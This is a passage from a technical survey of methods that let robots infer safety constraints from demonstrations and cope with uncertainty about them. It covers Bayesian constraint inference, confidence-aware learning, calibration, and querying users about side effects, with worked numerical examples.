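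BICRL estimates a penalty along with the set of constraints. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that it can learn from imperfect demonstrations, from fragments of trajectories, and in environments with random outcomes. A finite penalty makes a violation unlikely instead of impossible, so a single violation doesn't rule out a prohibition. Suppose the penalty for breaking a rule against C is 3. Under the model, a driver would take C on 1.8% of trips if the rule exists and 27% if it doesn't. If nine recorded trips take B and one takes C, a prior probability of 50% that the rule exists falls to 49%, whereas it would fall to zero if the prohibition were absolute.

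How far BICRL moves the boundary depends on how the designer uses the distribution. Liu and colleagues describe how to extract the most probable set of constraints from it. On the three routes with an even prior, this method forbids C after one trip, when the probability that C is forbidden reaches 58%. That result is as strict as the maximum-likelihood answer. With a prior of 1%, C stays open until the fifteenth trip.

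A low prior therefore works like a penalty on extra prohibitions, but it improves on the fixed threshold that Scobee and Sastry used because its threshold adjusts to the number of demonstrations. With a prior of 1%, the most probable set includes a prohibition only if it raises the log-likelihood per demonstration by more than $\ln(99)/N$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. That is 0.46 for ten trips and 0.046 for a hundred.

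BICRL can also run in stages, using the distribution from one run as the prior for the next. This is sound if each run uses new demonstrations. If a designer entered the same ten trips twice, the probability for C would rise from 96% to 99.8% without any new evidence.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose keeping the whole distribution over constraints and optimising a policy to be robust across it. Such a policy has to work under several plausible constraints, so it will usually be stricter than one that satisfies only the most probable constraint.

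Sampling becomes slow when the constraint is a neural network. VICRL, the method from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore approximates the true posterior $p$ with a simpler distribution $q$, and trains $q$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q}{p}\right].$$

This measure penalises $q$ much more heavily for including constraints that $p$ almost rules out than for leaving out constraints that are plausible under $p$. The approximation can therefore be too narrow, which makes the learner overconfident. The policy is then trained on an average constraint, so it can't distinguish a state with a well-supported score of 0.9 from one whose 0.9 is close to a guess.

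### Planning with a belief and updating it on the way

The uncertainty-aware planner by Chou and colleagues uses the whole belief to choose a route. It assumes that the forbidden region is a union of boxes and tries to find every set of boxes that would make the demonstrations locally optimal, meaning no small change would improve them. It finds the largest group of consistent constraints that itself forms a box, removes that group from the search, and repeats until none are left. Chou and colleagues prove that this covers all the consistent constraints in a finite number of rounds if the region is a union of boxes.

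Chou and colleagues then assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint that makes it locally optimal, and impossible under the rest. The updated belief is the prior with the inconsistent constraints removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. If we apply the same rule to the three routes, treating B as optimal whenever A is forbidden, ten trips on B leave the probability that C is forbidden at its prior value of 50%. This is because, under this likelihood, avoiding a pointless detour is never evidence that the detour is dangerous. The maximum-entropy model gives the same answer as $\beta$ grows without limit.

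Suppose a demonstration reveals the sides and bottom of a box-shaped obstacle standing on the ground, but not its height, which could be anything from 1 to 5 metres. With a uniform prior, a drone that crosses at height $h$ is safe with probability $(h-1)/4$. It must cross at 4.6 metres to keep the risk at 10%, and at 5 metres to guarantee safety.

The paper also tests a prior that makes a box's probability proportional to its size, and the resulting paths are more cautious. In this example, the probability of safety at height $h$ becomes $(h^2-1)/24$. Crossing at 4.6 metres now has a 16% risk, and the drone must climb to 4.75 metres to reduce it to 10%. The extra 15 centimetres come entirely from the prior, because the demonstration is the same.

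The planner also updates its belief about the obstacle's height during flight. If the drone touches the obstacle at 3 metres, the planner rules out every height below that, and if the drone passes safely at that height, the planner rules out every height above it. The planner can prepare contingency routes for these outcomes in advance, or calculate a new route when one occurs.

Chou and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor carrying a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. Their planner had one demonstration to learn from, and the quadrotor had too little time to take a route that satisfied every possible constraint. The first plan satisfied 69% of the possible constraints. On average, their planner broke 0.54 constraints per run. A method that sampled possible constraints and obeyed as many of them as it could broke 1.30, and an optimistic planner, which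 avoided only what was provably unsafe, broke 9.10.

In a second test, the quadrotor flew through a maze after five demonstrations, using a laser scanner that detected obstacles up to two metres away. A planner confined to the guaranteed-safe region had a control effort of 6.29. The uncertainty-aware planner had a control effort of 1.28 because it took a shortcut through space that was probably free. It avoided collisions by entering uncertain space only where the quadrotor could detect an obstacle in time to brake. An optimistic planner, which often explored a dead end, had a control effort of 5.51.

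The method therefore moves the boundary outwards from the guaranteed-safe region. This gives the agent more freedom, which can add almost no risk when the agent can sense a violation before it happens. But a bump sensor reveals a constraint only after the robot has broken it, and some constraints have no sensor at all, such as a rule against entering a room the owner considers private.

Planning with a belief over whole constraints also lets the planner account for cells that are likely to be forbidden together. If a route crosses 20 cells, and each is independently forbidden with probability 1%, the route breaks a rule with probability of about 18%. If a single rule forbids either all 20 cells or none of them, and each cell still has a 1% chance of being forbidden, the probability is only 1%. A learner that stores only a separate probability for each cell can't distinguish these cases.

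### Extra caution and generated trajectories

Xu and Liu treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately in their method, UAICRL (Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning). For randomness in the environment, they replace the limit on average cost with a limit on *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average cost over the worst x% of runs, for a chosen x.

The earlier delivery car, which crashed on one trip in 200, met its limit of 0.01 on average cost. But the worst quarter of its trips includes all the crashes, so the average cost of that quarter is 0.02, which exceeds the limit. This part of the method is always at least as strict as a limit on average cost, even if the learner knows the true constraint perfectly.

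Xu and Liu tested this part alone by giving agents the true constraints on HalfCheetah and adding random noise to the robot's movements. In most cases, limiting the worst quarter of outcomes led to fewer violations than limiting the average, but it sometimes made the robot too cautious to earn much reward. In a gridworld, the agent took a route farther from the forbidden cells, which is sensible if a random move could push it into one.

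For missing knowledge, UAICRL measures how much several versions of the constraint network disagree. It creates the versions by randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique called dropout. The measure is

$$H[\text{average prediction}] - \text{average of } H[\text{each prediction}],$$

where $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. Suppose one version gives a trajectory a 10% probability of being allowed and another gives it 90%. Their average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is epistemic uncertainty. If both versions give 50%, the difference is zero, so the measure finds no epistemic uncertainty even though neither version knows the answer.

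The method then tries to reduce the uncertainty by generating more training data. One generator learns to produce trajectories that resemble the expert's, which are added to the expert data and push the boundary outwards. Another learns to produce trajectories that resemble the current policy's, which are added to the data that the learner contrasts with the expert data and can push the boundary inwards. On a small grid, Xu and Liu found that the generator produced a path missing from the expert's recordings, and that the final constraint had fewer false prohibitions than the one learned by Anwar and colleagues' method.

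But nobody drove the generated path or confirmed that it was safe. The generator can fill a gap between two demonstrated paths even if the floor there has a hole in it. Generating paths this way adds the assumption that behaviour similar to the expert's is safe. That may be reasonable, but the network's uncertainty can fall without the designer learning anything new about the world.

UAICRL did better than most alternatives in three gridworlds where a random action replaced the agent's choice 1% of the time. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, followed by the reward earned before the first violation.

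| Method | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | 53%, 0.24 | 33%, 0.53 | 63%, 0.03 |
| Binary classifier | 33%, 0.45 | 19%, 0.72 | 58%, 0.13 |
| VICRL | 35%, 0.54 | 33%, 0.31 | 45%, 0.05 |
| UAICRL | 13%, 0.65 | 9%, 0.68 | 34%, 0.36 |

When random actions made up only 0.1% of steps, UAICRL's violation rates were 9%, 7% and 38%. Even a 50-step run would have only a 5% chance of including a random action, so randomness in the environment can't explain the 38% rate. Most of those violations must come from errors in the learned constraint or the policy.

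In tests on simulated robots, Xu and Liu also removed the stricter limit and the generated data from UAICRL, one at a time. Both reduced versions generally did better than the older methods, so each part seems to help.

### Choosing a level of confidence

With CA-ICRL (confidence-aware ICRL), the designer chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the method aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. Subramanian and colleagues explain it using the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe. This fraction is unknown, so the method represents the uncertainty about it with a Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1.

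The method works as follows:

1. A neural network compares a new trajectory with each expert trajectory. Each comparison produces two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional votes for "allowed" and "forbidden".
2. The votes set the two parameters of the Beta distribution. More votes make it narrower.
3. For a confidence level $\lambda$, the method takes the $1-\lambda$ quantile of the distribution as the trajectory's safety score. At 90% confidence, the true fraction should be above this score with probability 90%.
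4. The learner trains a policy under these scores, adjusts the network so that the demonstrations become more likely, and repeats.

The quantile can change with the amount of evidence even when the average stays the same. Beta distributions with parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) both have an average of 0.9. At 90% confidence, the first gives a score of 0.77 and the second gives 0.86, because the second represents about ten times as much evidence. More demonstrations can therefore loosen the constraint at the same confidence level.

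If a trajectory gets no votes, the Beta distribution is uniform and the trajectory's score is $1-\lambda$, which is 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.7 at 30%. Without evidence from the demonstrations, then, the designer's choice of confidence determines how strict the agent is. High confidence nearly restores the forbid-by-default rule. Below 50% confidence, the method uses a score above the distribution's median, which is more permissive than the evidence alone would justify.

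Subramanian and colleagues tested four confidence levels (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) on a simulated walking robot, using 150 expert trajectories at each level. As confidence rose, violations and reward both fell. This is better evidence that a designer can control strictness than the earlier VICRL results, in which the number of demonstrations changed along with the setting. Across their tasks, levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance. At 70%, the violation rate fell below 30% on four of five simulated robots, but not on the pendulum, where every method did poorly.

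They treat a violation rate below 30% as consistent with 70% confidence, but these are different quantities. The confidence level is the probability that the constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate is the share of runs in which the policy breaks the true rule. If a constraint is too loose in one place, the violation rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the policy goes there.

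The training objective also doesn't force the confidence level to be accurate, because it depends on the Beta distribution only through the quantile. A uniform distribution gives a score of 0.5 at 50% confidence, and a Beta distribution with parameters (3.3, 1) gives the same score at 90%. The network could therefore offset a higher confidence level by shifting its distributions upwards, and still fit the demonstrations equally well. The experiment with four levels suggests the network doesn't fully offset the increase in practice, since the agent did become stricter.

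CA-ICRL can also show when the designer needs more demonstrations. The designer sets a target reward and a confidence level. If the best policy under the learned constraint falls short of the target, the designer collects more demonstrations and trains again. Subramanian and colleagues found that, at 80% confidence, the walking robot needed more expert trajectories as they raised the target from 1,000 to 2,000.

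A low reward can have other causes, though. If policy training is failing, more demonstrations of the same behaviour may not help. The test can also be passed too soon, because the target is easier to reach when a constraint wrongly permits a dangerous shortcut. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee a policy without violations, and that it assumes a known reward and infallible experts.

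### Are the probabilities right where nobody went?

A learner's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match actual frequencies. For example, of the states it gives a 10% chance of being forbidden, about 10% are in fact forbidden. Calibration is necessary for a risk threshold to be meaningful, and it matters most in places that no demonstration reached, where an over-conservative constraint does most of its harm.

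Chou and colleagues checked their predicted number of violations against 500,000 simulated trials with the quadrotor and its payload. The percentages they report for the first plan and its contingencies imply about 0.53 expected violations per run, close to the measured 0.54. But they drew the true constraint for each trial from the learner's belief, so the trials confirm only that the planner calculates risk correctly if that belief is right, and can't show whether it is.

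Another of their experiments shows what happens when the belief is wrong. A simulated robot arm had to move around a storage rack after two demonstrations, and its belief allowed for only one box-shaped obstacle. The arm hit a second box on the lower shelf. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method added a second box to its model and updated the belief, and the arm reached the goal. Before the collision, the belief had given the true arrangement a probability of zero, so the risk calculation left out the second box, and a low calculated risk would not have protected the arm.

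Subramanian and colleagues measured calibration more directly. For each of five simulated robots, they generated 500 trajectories, half of which obeyed the true constraint. They sorted the trajectories into five groups by predicted probability and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{5} \frac{|B_m|}{500}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of trajectories in group $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the accuracy of the predictions in that group, and $\text{conf}$ is the confidence the network gave them. CA-ICRL had a lower error than VICRL on four robots and about the same error on the pendulum.

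An average like this can hide large errors far from the demonstrations. Suppose 450 of the trajectories resemble the demonstrations and the network's confidence is off by 2 percentage points on them, while the other 50 are unfamiliar and it is off by 40 points. If the two kinds of trajectory fall into separate groups, the overall error is only 5.8 points. To test the network's confidence on unfamiliar trajectories, a designer would have to report the error on them separately. A low overall error also wouldn't show that a 70% confidence bound holds 70% of the time, since a bound is supposed to sit below the best estimate.

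A weaker check is whether uncertainty grows as situations become stranger. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that an ideal model should keep its reward high while assigning more epistemic uncertainty to more severe disturbances. A learner that is equally confident everywhere fails this check, but passing it only shows that the uncertainties are in the right order. A learner could correctly rank one corridor as riskier than another and still estimate both risks at a tenth of their true values.

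VICRL performed poorly on PointGoal in Papadopoulos and Vouros's 2026 experiments, but this is only indirect evidence about calibration. We can't tell from the rewards and costs whether the problem was in the distribution over constraints or in the policy training.

Calibration is hardest for places like route C, which a good demonstrator would avoid whether or not it was forbidden. The demonstrations barely change the prior there, so the probability can be calibrated only if the prior is. A designer can base the prior on experience. If people have checked the unvisited floor in many similar homes and found that 3% of it was off limits, 3% is a reasonable starting point for the next home. An even prior has no such basis, and it implies that half of the unvisited floor is forbidden.

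Checking the prior takes many observations when the harm is serious. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such places are dangerous, a designer would need to check 299 of them at random and find no danger in any. The 0.1% threshold in the lion example would require checking 2,995 places with the same result.

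## Asking people or testing the environment before allowing more

If an errand crosses only one of thousands of unvisited places, the agent can ask about that one instead of checking them all. Undetermined behaviour stays forbidden until an answer or a test clears it, so an over-conservative constraint is only a starting point. How much of a drawback its caution is then depends on how many questions the agent needs to ask and how far it can trust the answers.

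### What one question is worth

Suppose that three recorded trips have left a 0.72 probability that route C is forbidden, and a new task makes C worth 3 more than B. Let $H$ be the harm of taking C if it is forbidden. The agent can do one of three things:

- It can stay on B and gain nothing.
- It can take C without asking. It gains 3 with probability 0.28 and does harm $H$ with probability 0.72, so the expected gain is $0.84 - 0.72H$.
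- It can ask, and take C only if the answer is yes. If answers are always right, the expected gain is 0.84, less the cost of the question.

Taking C without asking beats staying on B only if the harm $H$ is below about 1.17. Asking is the best option if the loss from asking is less than both 0.84 and $0.72H$. When $H$ is 0.5, asking is best only if that loss is below 0.36, because the agent could take C without asking instead.

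An answer is worth more if the errand recurs. Over 100 trips, a correct answer gains 84 in expectation. Trying C once as a test also becomes more attractive. If the agent would notice a violation immediately and return to B, the test has a positive expected value as long as $H$ is below 117. But if C is a violation, the test does harm that asking would have avoided, and it can't detect a violation that leaves no trace.

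### Choosing what to ask about

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) consider a household robot whose user has given it a goal but hasn't listed everything it may disturb on the way. The robot has no demonstrations, but it knows how its actions change the world. It sorts features of the world, such as whether a carpet is clean, into *free* features it may change, *locked* features it must not change, and *unknown* features. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise, which is a forbid-by-default rule for side effects.

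In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet. Other paths require opening a door, and some of those also require moving one of two boxes. The robot might usefully ask about the carpet, the door and the two boxes. It has no reason to ask about a third box or a door elsewhere, because its best policy would leave them alone whatever the user allowed.

The robot finds the relevant features as follows:

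1. It computes the best policy with every unknown feature free, and notes which unknown features that policy changes.
2. It locks some of the noted features, computes the best policy again, and notes any new features.
3. It repeats step 2 until it has covered every combination of noted features. It skips a combination if a policy it has already found must still be the best. In the example, this rules out 11 of the 16 combinations.

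The robot may then ask one question about at most $k$ features. Let $u(Q,F)$ be the reward of its best permitted policy after asking about the features $Q$, when the features $F$ are the ones the user really considers free. The *maximum regret* of $Q$ is

$$\text{MR}(Q) = \max_{Q',\,F}\,\big[u(Q',F) - u(Q,F)\big],$$

where $Q'$ is any other question of the same size. This is the most reward the robot could lose by having asked the wrong question. The robot picks the question for which this number is smallest.

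Suppose the robot already has a permitted path with a reward of 0. Crossing the carpet and moving a box has a reward of 10, crossing the carpet alone 9, and going through the door 6. These rewards are invented. The robot may ask about two features. The table gives the regret of each question in the relevant cases.

| Question | Carpet and box free | Only carpet free | Only door free | Maximum regret |
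|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and box | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Carpet and door | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Box and door | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The best question is about the carpet and the door. An older greedy method, Chain of Adversaries, starts with the most valuable path, which needs the carpet and the box, so its question is about those two instead.

A badly chosen question reduces the robot's reward but not its safety, because the robot still changes only what the user has approved. Zhang, Durfee and Singh can therefore use rough approximations to choose the question in larger problems.

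The experiments used a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. A permitted path always existed along the edge. The method always found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret, much faster than an exhaustive search. The greedy method did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, and almost any question was good when it could ask about nearly all of them. The largest advantage came when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. The users were simulated and always answered correctly.

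Minimising maximum regret does not account for how likely each answer is, so it may waste a question on dirty carpets when the user almost certainly objects to them. In further tests where each feature had a known probability of being free, the method still had lower expected regret than the greedy method unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

### When the strict default leaves no route

The 2018 method improves on a permitted policy that the robot already has, so it can't help with the errand to B3 on the nine-cell grid, where closing the whole bottom row leaves no permitted route.

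Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, require a policy to reach the goal while leaving locked and unknown features alone. The robot asks about one feature at a time, and stops when it has found such a policy or proved that none exists. It aims to ask as few questions as possible on average, using a prior probability that each feature is free.

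For the trip to B3, the agent should ask about B3 first. If B3 is forbidden, no route is possible, and the agent can report this after one question. If B3 is allowed, the agent can take the top route to G and step down, for a score of 5. The bottom route would score 7, but only if B1 and B2 are also allowed. If each has an independent 50% chance of being allowed, asking about both adds 0.5 to the expected score. The agent can skip asking about the second square if the first is forbidden, so it asks 1.5 more questions on average, and asking is worthwhile if each question lowers the score by less than about 0.33.

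In the paper's example, one path changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free to change with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because both paths need it and a no ends the search. An obvious alternative is to pick the path most likely to be permitted and start with whichever of its features is most likely to be free, which here is feature 2 or 3. This takes 2.24 questions on average.

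To find such questions, the robot keeps two lists. One contains the sets of features that each path needs, here {1, 2} and {1, 3}. If every set on this list contains a locked feature, no path is permitted. The other contains the minimal sets of features that would block every path if locked, here {1} and {2, 3}. If every set on this list contains a free feature, some path is permitted. A simple rule scores each feature by the progress it is likely to make on both lists:

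$$\text{score} = P(\text{free}) \times \text{share of blocking sets} + P(\text{locked}) \times \text{share of path sets}.$$

Each share is the fraction of the remaining sets that contain the feature. Feature 1 scores $0.5 \times \tfrac12 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$, and features 2 and 3 score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about feature 1.

This rule can use more questions than necessary when a permitted path is unlikely to exist. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, the rule still starts with feature 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second rule, which estimates how many questions remain after each answer, starts with feature 2 and needs 2.09.

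Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested both rules on six-by-six grids with walls and 10 to 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. Both rules came close to the smallest possible average number of questions, and the second came closer. Finding the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, but both rules were much faster. Rules that aimed only at finding a path did well when most carpets were likely to be free, and rules that aimed only at proving that no path existed did well when most were likely to be locked. On a larger grid with 40 carpets, the second rule asked the fewest questions of any rule tested.

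### Asking for demonstrations

A learner can also choose a task and ask someone to do it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) assumes that a person brings the same unstated concerns, such as courtesy to other drivers, to every task. It represents these concerns as a reward $\theta_\star$ that the learner doesn't know. Each task adds its own known reward $R$, and the person acts to maximise $\theta_\star + R$.

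If the learner can design the tasks, it can find $\theta_\star$ by binary search. Each state has a hidden value between −1 and 1, relative to a reference state worth 0. In every task, the person can stay in a state or move to the reference state. If they stay when the task adds nothing to a state's value, the hidden value is at least zero, and the next task subtracts 0.5 to see whether they still stay. Each demonstration halves the possible range for every state at once, so seven are enough to find all the values to within 0.01. But this asks a lot of the person, because each demonstration must show what they would do from every state.

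The learner could measure a driver's dislike of route A in the same way, by offering increasing bonuses for taking it. If A is worth −2 and B is worth 1, a consistent driver will decline a bonus of 2 and accept a bonus of 4, so A's value must be between −3 and −1.

When the learner can't choose its tasks, Amin and colleagues have it propose a policy for each task as it comes. The person gives a demonstration only if the proposal falls short of the best policy by more than $\epsilon$. With $d$ features, the number of such mistakes is at most proportional to $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, however many tasks follow. The learner keeps a region of possible values for $\theta_\star$ and bases each proposal on the region's centre. Each mistake shrinks the region's volume by at least a fixed share (about 9.5% for four features). A mistake wastes some time if the person catches it before the robot moves,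 but it may cause an accident if the person notices it only once the robot is moving.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose tasks to locate the boundary of a forbidden region. Their learner knows what the demonstrator is minimising, such as the length of the path. It works as follows:

1. It finds the points where each demonstration presses against the unknown constraint, using the KKT conditions.
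2. It fits a Gaussian process to these points. This gives an estimate of the constraint everywhere, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. It draws several plausible constraints from the Gaussian process. On the boundary of each, it finds the point where the uncertainty is greatest.
4. It picks a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that a short path between them should press against the real boundary nearby.
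5. It asks for demonstrations between these starts and goals, adds them to the data and repeats.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They measured how many sampled points each learner correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system | Chosen tasks | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 100% | 99.12% |
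| Unicycle, third constraint | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

On the quadcopter, choosing the tasks cut errors from 5.8% to 0.8%. These errors include safe points the learner forbade and unsafe points it allowed. The method also did better on a real robot arm, though Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figures because the arm's seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

In this method the demonstrator does all the moving, so the learner doesn't have to break the constraint to find it. The learner may still request a task that starts or ends in a forbidden place, because its settings allow some points with an estimated safety probability as low as 30%. A person would have to notice this and refuse, and the refusal would be informative. The simulated demonstrations came from an optimisation program, so these tests don't show how well the method works with people's less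 efficient paths.

### Stop signals and corrections

People may find it easier to stop a robot than to show it what to do. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the person only has to end a run when it becomes unsafe. The stopped runs train a warning system, whose warnings can switch the robot to a backup mode. Earlier methods required more from the person, such as steering the robot back to safety, telling it which direction to go, or physically tracing the boundary.

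Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set the threshold for a warning. Suppose the designer has a fixed score for how dangerous a state looks, and 19 new runs that a person stopped. If the threshold is just low enough to catch all 19, the chance of missing the next such run is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee holds only if the next run comes from the same distribution as the 19, so it doesn't cover a new building or a new task.

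Under a strict forbid-by-default rule, the robot never tries behaviour whose safety is undetermined, so a person never has a reason to stop it there and the robot learns nothing new. To learn from stop signals, the robot has to go a little beyond the inferred safe set while a person is ready to stop it.

That safeguard has to act in time. At 20 m/s, the demonstrator's car from the braking example needs 33 metres to stop, or 53 if the person takes one second to react. At 40 metres from a wall the car may still look safe, but with that delay it would hit the wall even if the person decided to stop it then. The resulting label would also be misleading, because the car became unsafe before the person pressed the button.

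If the person was not watching, or would not have recognised a violation, their silence is not evidence that a run was acceptable. A correction gives more information than a stop because it also shows a better action. This can help a robot that has identified its current path as wrong but has no demonstration of how to leave it.

### Exploring the environment

Ordinary exploration methods favour states the agent has rarely visited. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that the guarantees for such methods usually assume the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. But most physical systems would break before they had explored enough. For example, a robot that falls down the stairs while exploring can't go back and try the lift.

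Yue and colleagues study exploration for ICRL. Their agent doesn't observe costs. In each state that it visits, it records which action an expert would take there and where its own action leads. It uses these records to estimate the expert's policy and the dynamics, and so to work out which actions would have earned more than the expert's. After $N$ samples of an action in a state, the error in its inferred cost is at most roughly

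$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2N}},$$

where $\ell$ grows slowly with $N$, and $\sigma$ depends on the problem.

Two proposed algorithms guide the agent's exploration. BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction) replaces the reward with a bound on the error in the agent's estimates, so the agent explores where those estimates are worst. PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration) considers only policies that might still be optimal, meaning those that earn nearly as much reward as the best estimated policy and have an estimated cost close enough to the limit.

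Both methods guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the inferred set of constraints is close to the set that the expert's true policy and the true dynamics would give. For BEAR, the number of samples needed is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, S A}{(1-\gamma)^2\, \varepsilon^2},$$

with $S$ states, $A$ actions and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The bound is also very sensitive to the discount factor, because $\sigma$ itself contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. If everything else stays the same, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the bound about a million times.

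The theorem limits how many samples the agent needs, but not how many violations it commits while collecting them. BEAR sends the agent to poorly known places whether or not they are forbidden. PCSE's cost restriction offers little protection at first, because it allows a margin of four times the current error. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the initial error is 10 and the margin is 40. An agent with a cost of at most 1 per step can never have a total discounted cost above 10, so the restriction excludes nothing in the first round. PCSE also favours policies with high rewards, because hidden constraints are likely to be there, so it may send the agent down a route like A. Such exploration is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot would need separate protection.

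Yue and colleagues compared six exploration strategies in four gridworlds, and PCSE needed the fewest samples to reach similar performance. In two of the gridworlds, the inferred constraint never fully matched the true one, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route. The learner looks for the smallest constraint that explains the expert's behavior, so more samples wouldn't have revealed those cells. Exploring can therefore show the agent where route C leads and that the expert would earn less there, but the agent still needs an answer from a person or a visible violation to learn whether C is allowed.

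### Wrong answers

Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume that the user's answers are correct. Once the user calls a feature free, the robot never doubts it. Suppose instead that people answer wrongly 5% of the time, whether or not route C is forbidden. After a yes, the probability that C is forbidden falls from 72% to 12%, not to zero. If the agent always acts on a yes, the expected gain from asking is

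$$0.28 \times 0.95 \times 3 - 0.72 \times 0.05 \times H \approx 0.80 - 0.036H,$$

less the cost of the question. This is positive only if the harm is below about 22. If C has a lion on it, with a harm of 999, the agent should stay on B even after a yes, so the question was pointless. For one yes to be enough, people would have to answer wrongly less than about once in 850 times.

Three independent yes answers would also be enough, since they reduce the probability that C is forbidden to about 0.04%. Asking the same person three times would not give independent answers, because someone who has never heard of the lion will say yes every time. A wrong no does less damage on each trip but can last longer, because the agent stays on B, nothing goes wrong, and nobody has a reason to revisit the answer.

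### Too many questions

A robot might disturb many things in a home, and asking about all of them would be, in the words of Zhang, Durfee and Singh, "unbearably tedious to the user". People who face a stream of questions may also start saying yes without thinking, so each extra question could raise the error rate on all the others.

One way to limit the questions is to stop when the remaining regret is small enough. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses this rule when asking people about rewards. In that paper, policies chosen between questions to minimise the greatest possible regret had far lower true regret than policies chosen to maximise the worst-case reward. On the nine-cell grid, once the agent knows that B3 is allowed, asking about B1 and B2 can gain at most 2 on each trip. If the agent will make the trip only once and the penalty for asking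 is more than 2, it should take the top route without asking.

A robot can also ask about a group of things at once. If the user feels the same way about all boxes, one answer is enough. But if only one box contains glasses and the user is thinking of the others, their answer will allow the robot to break the glasses.

### Questions that people can't judge

Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume that the user understands the features the robot asks about. People can say whether a carpet may get dirty, but they can't usefully say whether a neural network's score of 0.3 should count as forbidden, or whether a car may exceed a certain discounted total of tailgating. Asking for a demonstration avoids this problem, because someone can drive safely around an obstacle without being able to describe its boundary.

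Sometimes the person doesn't know the answer; a passenger may not know whether a bridge can hold a lorry. The robot then has to accept "I don't know" and either keep the bridge forbidden or ask someone else, because a passenger forced to answer yes or no will guess.

The wording of the question matters too, because someone can truthfully answer no to "Is route A against the rules?" even if the road makes passengers sick. Asking "Would you mind if I took route A?" can also reveal the error in the assumed reward.

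The robot can't ask about something missing from its model. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model doesn't include that side effect. Treating unknown features as locked wouldn't help, since the rug's cleanliness isn't on the list of features. The paper suggests learning from the user's feedback or having someone change the environment, which here could mean moving the rug. Feedback comes after the agent has acted, so learning from it works best when someone can clean up the damage.

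### Permissions that don't carry over

A permission often depends on conditions that nobody mentioned. Zhang, Durfee and Singh give the example of a user who doesn't mind open interior doors as long as the exterior doors are closed. If the robot records only that it is free to open interior doors, it may let the cat out.

They suggest letting the robot ask more precise questions, such as whether it may open a door if it closes the door before finishing. Closing the door takes one extra step, so once the robot knows this is allowed, it gains little by asking whether it may leave the door open. In their experiments, a robot using the minimax-regret method asked about the carpet next, while one using the greedy method kept asking about the door.

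A test result, like a person's answer, may not hold when conditions change. If a car with strong brakes safely approaches a wall at 20 m/s, that doesn't show that a car with weak brakes can do the same. The designer can record the conditions for each answer or test, and forbid the behaviour again when they change. But if the conditions are too detailed, every day will count as a new context and the robot will have to repeat all its questions.

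Permissions can also expire without any visible change. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that route C becomes forbidden, and a violation would do 27 units of harm. The agent gains 3 units by taking C, so it should take C only while the probability that C is forbidden is below 10%. That probability is 9.6% five months after a reliable yes and 11.4% after six, so the agent should ask again before taking C in the sixth month.
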